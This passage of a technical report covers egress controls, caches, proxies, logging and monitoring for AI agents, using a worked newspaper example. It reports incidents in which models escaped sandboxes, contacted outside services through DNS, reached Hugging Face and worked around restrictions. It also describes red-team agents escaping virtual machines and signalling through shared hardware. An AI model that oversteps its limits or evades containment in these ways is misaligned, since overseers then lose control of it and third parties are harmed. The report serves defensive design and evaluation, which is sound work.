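*WebRetriever* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that web-agent tests have been moving from stored pages towards live ones. Stored pages are stable but capture little of how an agent explores a site or copes with changes. *WebCoach* (2025) uses live sites for similar reasons, noting that real users face problems such as changing content, login gates and altered page layouts.

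*LiveWeb-IE* (2026) compared data extraction from pages saved in the early 2010s with extraction from the same sites in November 2025, using 10 pages from each of 10 websites. It included only pages where the fact to be extracted was still there and unchanged, so that any difference in results came from the rest of the page. It measured F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of right values that were found. With GPT-4o, F1 fell by an average of 15.1% on the live versions for programs that relied on the page's code, and by 8.2% for a second method, VGS. With another model, the drops were 17.5% and 8.6%.

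These figures probably overstate the problem for an operator whose stored copies are recent. The study compared versions more than a decade apart, and modern pages are more complicated. It did not test a copy made within the last week, which might be as difficult as the live page.

Live tests also get harder to interpret as time passes. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that an answer can become wrong when the underlying data change, and that bot checks interfere with the test. *LongSearchEval* (2026) notes that the pages behind an old result may have changed, moved, disappeared or become blocked by the time someone rechecks it, so it keeps excerpts of the pages alongside the records of its 1,600 runs.

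A practical approach for most developers is to compare versions of an agent on stored pages, then run a small test on live sites that have agreed to it. The live test needs supervision because an agent that loses its practice form may submit the real one, as Anthropic's research model did.

### Old copies and missing pages

Stored pages mislead most when neither the agent nor the user knows they are old. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a developer who wanted to use a new type of table in Slack. The fetcher returned an old copy of Slack's documentation, and Claude mistook it for the current version because outdated documentation looks like current documentation.

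A date on each copy would help show how old it is, and a developer can tell the model to check the time stamp on Anthropic's results. OpenAI warns that offline search may not give the time a page was copied, and advises against using it for audits or to prove what a page contained on a given day. OpenAI also doesn't promise to refresh any particular address on a schedule.

Whole categories of page may be missing from the stored copies. OpenAI lists four: sites that block crawlers, pages that need a login, content that depends heavily on scripts, and pages that are new or rarely visited. If a page is missing, ChatGPT can't retrieve it through offline search, and the user has to paste the text, upload a file or use live search where the workspace allows it.

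Interactive sites are the hardest to store. The flood site builds a page for each street, so a crawler that stored only the search form would have none of the records. To copy them all, it would have to submit the name of every street in the country, and the agency might reasonably regard this as an attack. A better solution is to ask the agency for the whole data set as one file and let agents search that.

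Anything that changes the outside world needs a live connection. An agent cannot report a blocked drain, renew a library book or buy shoes using a stored copy of a page. An operator whose agents do research and then act on it can give them stored pages for the research and live access to a short allowlist of sites for the final step.

### What site owners want

A provider's index may follow site owners' wishes more closely than a live fetcher does. For example, OpenAI's offline search may lack pages from sites that bar crawlers through robots.txt, a file that many live fetchers ignore. Honoring these refusals leaves gaps in the index that annoy users.

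Stored copies also disadvantage site owners, who get no advertising income when an agent reads a copy and no record of the visit in their access logs. If an owner corrects an error or deletes a page about a private person, the old text can stay in the store for months. An operator with its own store should offer a contact address for removal requests, and delete its copy of a page if it later finds that the page is gone.

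Building a store also raises copyright issues, because it involves copying and keeping other people's work. Whether this is lawful depends on the country, the purpose and the site's terms. OpenAI lists the use of content with licence restrictions as a risk of giving a coding agent internet access, and those restrictions still apply to stored pages. An operator can reduce the problem by starting with sources whose licences permit copying, such as Wikipedia, and by keeping other copies only as long as it needs them.

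### Hostile text in a stored page

A cache that never fetches pages it hasn't stored protects websites by preventing the agent from connecting to them, regardless of the page's content or the model's output. It can't protect the agent in the same way, because the agent still reads the stored pages, which OpenAI warns may contain malicious instructions.

Storing pages makes an attack somewhat harder, because the attacker has to get the malicious page into the index first and can't change it when a particular agent arrives. The operator can scan each copy before any agent reads it, and deleting one copy protects every agent that uses the store. The saved page is also useful evidence if something goes wrong. But a crawler that identifies itself can receive a hostile version that human visitors never see, and that version may stay in the store after the site's owner has repaired the damage.

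If hostile text misleads the agent, a strict cache still prevents it from sending private data to the attacker by opening a page, because the cache refuses every address it does not hold. The agent may still be able to send data in other ways, such as through an email tool or a connection to the company's database. OpenAI advises developers whose research also involves private records to run the public web search and the private lookups in separate requests.

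## How are the controls combined and tested?

Suppose a newspaper runs an agent that answers reporters' questions from official unemployment figures. Nearly all its work is reading, and the national statistics office publishes most of what it needs on one host, stats.example.net. The agent has a shell in a sandbox that can reach only a decrypting proxy. It also has a fetcher outside the sandbox, which checks a cache of web pages and fetches anything missing through the proxy. The proxy allows GET requests to the statistics office and blocks everything else.

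### Three requests through the chain

A reporter asks how unemployment among under-25s has changed in each region. The agent makes three requests:

1. It opens last year's annual table. The cache holds a copy that is six days old, well under the 30-day limit for this host, so the fetcher returns the text with the date of the copy.
2. It opens a release that the office published this morning. The cache has no copy, so the fetcher writes a new request without cookies or other user data. The proxy checks the host, the method and the IP address, adds the newspaper's label with a random run identifier, signs the request and sends it.
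3. The release has no regional figures for young people, but the office has an order form for unpublished tables. The fetcher can't submit forms, so the agent writes a short script that sends a POST request. The script's only way out is the proxy, which decrypts the request and refuses it.

| | Annual table | New release | Order form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Returns a stored copy | Has no copy, so stores the response | Plays no part |
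| Fetcher | Passes on the text and the copy's date | Writes a request without user data | Plays no part |
| Proxy | Receives no request | Sends the request | Refuses the request |
| Label | None needed | Names the operator and the run | None needed |
| Log | One cached request | One live request | One refused request and an alert |
| Statistics office | Receives nothing | Receives one signed GET | Receives nothing |

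The fetcher has to write the log record for the annual table itself, because the proxy never handles that request.

The wording of the refusal also matters, because a bare error code looks like a fault, which an agent may try to get around. Southern notes that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. The proxy should therefore return a sentence explaining that the newspaper does not allow form submissions and that the agent should report what it could not find. The reporter can then decide whether to order the table. Since the agent may ignore the explanation, a second refused attempt could end the run.

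### Which control helps with which harm?

In this table, "prevents" applies only within the limits given in the same cell.

| Control | Private data leaves | Damage to third parties | Hostile instructions | Test answers on the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny proxy | Prevents, for unlisted hosts | Prevents, for unlisted hosts and methods | Prevents, for pages on unlisted hosts | Prevents, for unlisted hosts |
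| Label | Does nothing | Helps trace | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Host-keyed log | Detects large uploads | Detects some cases, helps trace the rest | Helps trace the page | Detects visits to known answer pages |
| Identity-stripping fetcher | Prevents, for headers and cookies | Prevents, for the user's own accounts | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Stored copies only | Prevents, for web requests | Prevents, for web requests | Does nothing | Prevents, if the operator has removed the answers |

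None of the five controls stops a model from following hostile instructions on a page it is allowed to read. The newspaper's agent runs little risk of this while it reads official tables. If the operator added a discussion forum to the allowlist, the agent would need much tighter limits on what it could send.

### Checks before each run

An allowlist in a configuration file does not prove that the sandbox enforces it. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox's isolation before each evaluation. The newspaper could do something similar with a script that runs inside the sandbox, under the agent's own account, and attempts a fixed set of connections:

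| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Direct connection to an outside IP address, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Fails |
| Name lookup for an outside host | Fails |
| Request through the proxy to an unlisted host | Proxy refuses and logs it |
| Request through the proxy to the cloud metadata address | Proxy refuses and logs it |
| POST to a permitted test page | Proxy refuses and logs it |
| GET to the same test page | Succeeds, with the right label and a log record |

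The last attempt is included because a proxy that refused everything would pass all the others. The newspaper should own the outside servers used as targets so that it can confirm that nothing reached them, because a program can report a failed connection after its DNS lookup has already reached an outside server. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in September an OpenAI model in training contacted an external chatbot through DNS lookups.

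LatticeFlow AI's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a much simpler commercial check. It retrieves an environment's network settings through Anthropic's API and gives a score of 1 if they restrict outgoing traffic to an allowlist and 0 if they don't. LatticeFlow AI states that the check does not verify enforcement while the agent runs and that it returns an error for environments that customers host themselves. The score also doesn't depend on the allowlist's length, so allowlists of three hosts and three hundred hosts would both get a 1. The check is still worth running after every change of settings, because it takes seconds and catches the worst mistake, an environment with no restriction at all.

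Scripts test only the routes that somebody thought of, so Anthropic also recommends that evaluators have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by analysing the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. A person should supervise closely, and the model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The exercise should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A newspaper doesn't need this much testing for a statistics agent, but it is reasonable for a hacking test that will run thousands of times.

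Anthropic also recommends two measures that take almost no effort. Evaluators should confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for another way when the intended one is blocked. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be online, while a description becomes false and may lead the model to treat real websites as part of a simulation.

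### Stopping when a control fails

A control fails closed if its failure stops the agent, and fails open if the agent carries on without it. The newspaper's proxy fails closed because the sandbox has no other route to the network. Its log probably fails open, since many proxies keep forwarding requests when they can't write a record. The operator has to configure the proxy to refuse requests when it can't log them, then test both controls in a trial run by turning off first the proxy and then the log storage.

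A run can continue through a short loss of connection to the append-only storage if the proxy can hold records on its own disk. One gigabyte holds about 3.3 million records at 300 bytes each. Records are less safe on the proxy's disk, so the proxy should send them on as soon as the connection returns and stop the run if it doesn't return within, say, ten minutes.

OpenAI applies the same principle to the model itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job gets an identifier, and the software that generates model output checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher stops the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room is unavailable, every request for model output fails, so an outage can halt a great deal of research at once.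 That is a serious drawback, but the design ensures that a broken monitor cannot leave models running unwatched.

Stopping the model does not necessarily stop the programs it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may continue after the job loses its authorisation. A script that sends ten requests a second could send 350 during the 35-second delay and keep going afterwards. An operator who stops a run should therefore close its network connection at the same time, for example by cancelling the token that identifies the run to the proxy.

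### Comparing the log with the transcript

Network records and transcripts come from different parts of the system, so each can expose gaps in the other. After a run, a program can compare the two:

1. It lists every tool call that could have caused network traffic, with its start and end times and any address it contains.
2. It matches each proxy record to a call by host and time.
3. It follows redirects and page components back to the page that caused them.
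4. It reports whatever is left on either side.

Suppose one of the newspaper's runs produces 60 proxy records. Of these, 41 match pages that the agent asked for, 12 are redirects and six come from installing a charting package. The last record is of a request to an unfamiliar host, made while no tool was running. The request most likely came from a program that an earlier command left running in the background, but somebody has to check.

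A tool call with no matching record can be more serious. If the agent read a cached page, the fetcher's records will show it. Otherwise, the request may have left by a route the operator doesn't control, which makes every other run in the same environment suspect.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, starting with classifiers that need little compute and read the model's internal activity. OpenAI says that, for its most sensitive work, the last automated layer checks the transcript against network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person.

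### Measuring coverage

These checks apply only to agents that run inside the system. To find the others, an operator needs an independent list, such as the bills for model use. If the newspaper's bill shows 10,000 runs in a month and its proxy recorded 9,100, coverage is 91%. The missing 900 may include runs that never used the network, but some could be experiments on a developer's laptop with an ordinary internet connection.

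According to CNA, METR estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring could cover between 75% and 94% of the traffic from its internal agents running models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

Coverage matters most where the risk is highest, and an average can hide gaps there. The Hugging Face incident began in hacking evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room.

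### What organisations changed in 2026

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI all restricted their agents' access to the internet after the incidents, but to different degrees.

Anthropic first suspended live access only for hacking tests and some others that it considered high-risk. It then suspended access for all its internal evaluations, and will restore it only once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. The company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added the classifier that blocks an action before the tool runs and moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. Its computing clusters also block outgoing traffic by default, but that resulted from a wider security effort that began in April, before the company knew of the incidents.

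AISI still permits internet access in its tests, but staff now have to justify it each time. It is extending the fine-grained network controls it already had in all its other evaluations to its simulated networks, and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. This is reasonable because AISI has to find out what a capable attacker could do with a model, and a real attacker would have internet access. However, this approach relies more on monitoring than Anthropic's suspension does.

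OpenAI removed all live internet access from frontier model training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages where models can still practise browsing and using applications. On 20 September a model got out of this environment through a DNS misconfiguration, and OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days.

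During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or harder to hide. The agents did escape from virtual machines and found ways to pass messages between isolated machines through shared hardware. OpenAI has fixed some of these flaws and has made such attacks part of its safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that it uses to decide whether training may proceed.

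Offline training does not cover a model's later use. Once OpenAI's employees start working with a model, they can give it much wider access to the internet and internal systems. OpenAI says it then relies more on alignment, system safeguards and live monitoring.

### Tests on known cases

Anthropic tested its new blocks against the cases in its October report, and they stopped every one. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

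Both results are useful, since a monitor that misses a known case is plainly inadequate. They are much weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new cases, because the people who built them knew what had happened and could adjust them until they worked. The known cases are also only those that somebody found, so they probably leave out the subtlest behaviour.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Suppose a monitor catches ten cases out of ten. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *m* reaches about 26%. A monitor that misses one case in four could still get a perfect score on ten cases. If future cases differ from the tested ones, its miss rate on them could be even higher.

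The September escape is better evidence because the monitors had to detect it as it happened. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one case, and the escape was fairly conspicuous because an environment that should have been offline was sending traffic to the internet.

An operator can learn more about a monitor by testing it on cases withheld from the people who build it. Sampling traffic that set off no alert also helps. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that its first layer clears to the next layer, which gives it a chance to discover what the first layer misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, treats how far any such measurement carries over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question.

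### Rare events and false alarms

A monitor for rare events produces mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate. Anthropic's July review offers realistic numbers: 141,006 runs, of which six reached real systems. Suppose a monitor flags all six and also flags a small share of the harmless runs, and a person needs five minutes to read each one:

| Harmless runs flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time |
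|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,050 | 0.09% | 588 hours |
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% | 118 hours |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% | 12 hours |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% | Under 2 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer would read about 235 harmless transcripts for each real incident. False-alarm rates per action are even easier to misread. If a classifier checks every tool call and wrongly flags one in 10,000, a run with 200 calls has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag some 2,800 of these runs.

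Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms come to expect the next one to be false too. Anthropic found a related problem in its checks on training environments, where staff sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives and flawed environments stayed in use. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that for the highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule is workable only if such alerts are rare, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions through Control Room.

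Running several checks in sequence reduces the number of alerts people have to read. If a second monitor dismisses 98% of the 1,410 false alarms, 28 are left for people to review. This assumes the monitors make different mistakes, so a network record is a more useful second check than another model reading the same transcript. In an offline environment, false alarms nearly disappear because every successful outside connection should trigger an alert.

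### What the controls cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely by type of work. Its security changes also caused research delays, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features. Most of that work happened before the July incidents, so it is not a measure of the effort that egress controls alone require.

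The controls would be far less of a burden for the newspaper. Its agent reads one host, the allowlist has a single real entry, and an engineer could probably build the proxy, the log and the pre-run script in a few weeks. The reporter could no longer have the agent order unpublished tables, but a person can do that in five minutes. Latency is a minor concern for stored pages, which arrive faster than live ones. A classifier that takes one second to check each tool call would add more than three minutes to a run with 200 calls, which is tolerable overnight but irritating for somebody waiting for an answer.

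Physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at them around the world, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes from Fortune. He doubts that the extra security would justify it.

Evaluators also lose some realism. Anthropic has taken some public tests offline and dropped others, and a model may behave differently in an artificial environment than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when watched.

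Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. Missing pages and odd errors in an offline test could therefore lead the model to guess wrongly what the evaluator wants. Hsu and Arnesen did not compare offline tests with online ones, so their results don't show how large this effect would be. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. A smaller operator could do the same by comparing how often its agents respect a refusal during tests with how often they do so in ordinary use, as recorded in the proxy's logs.
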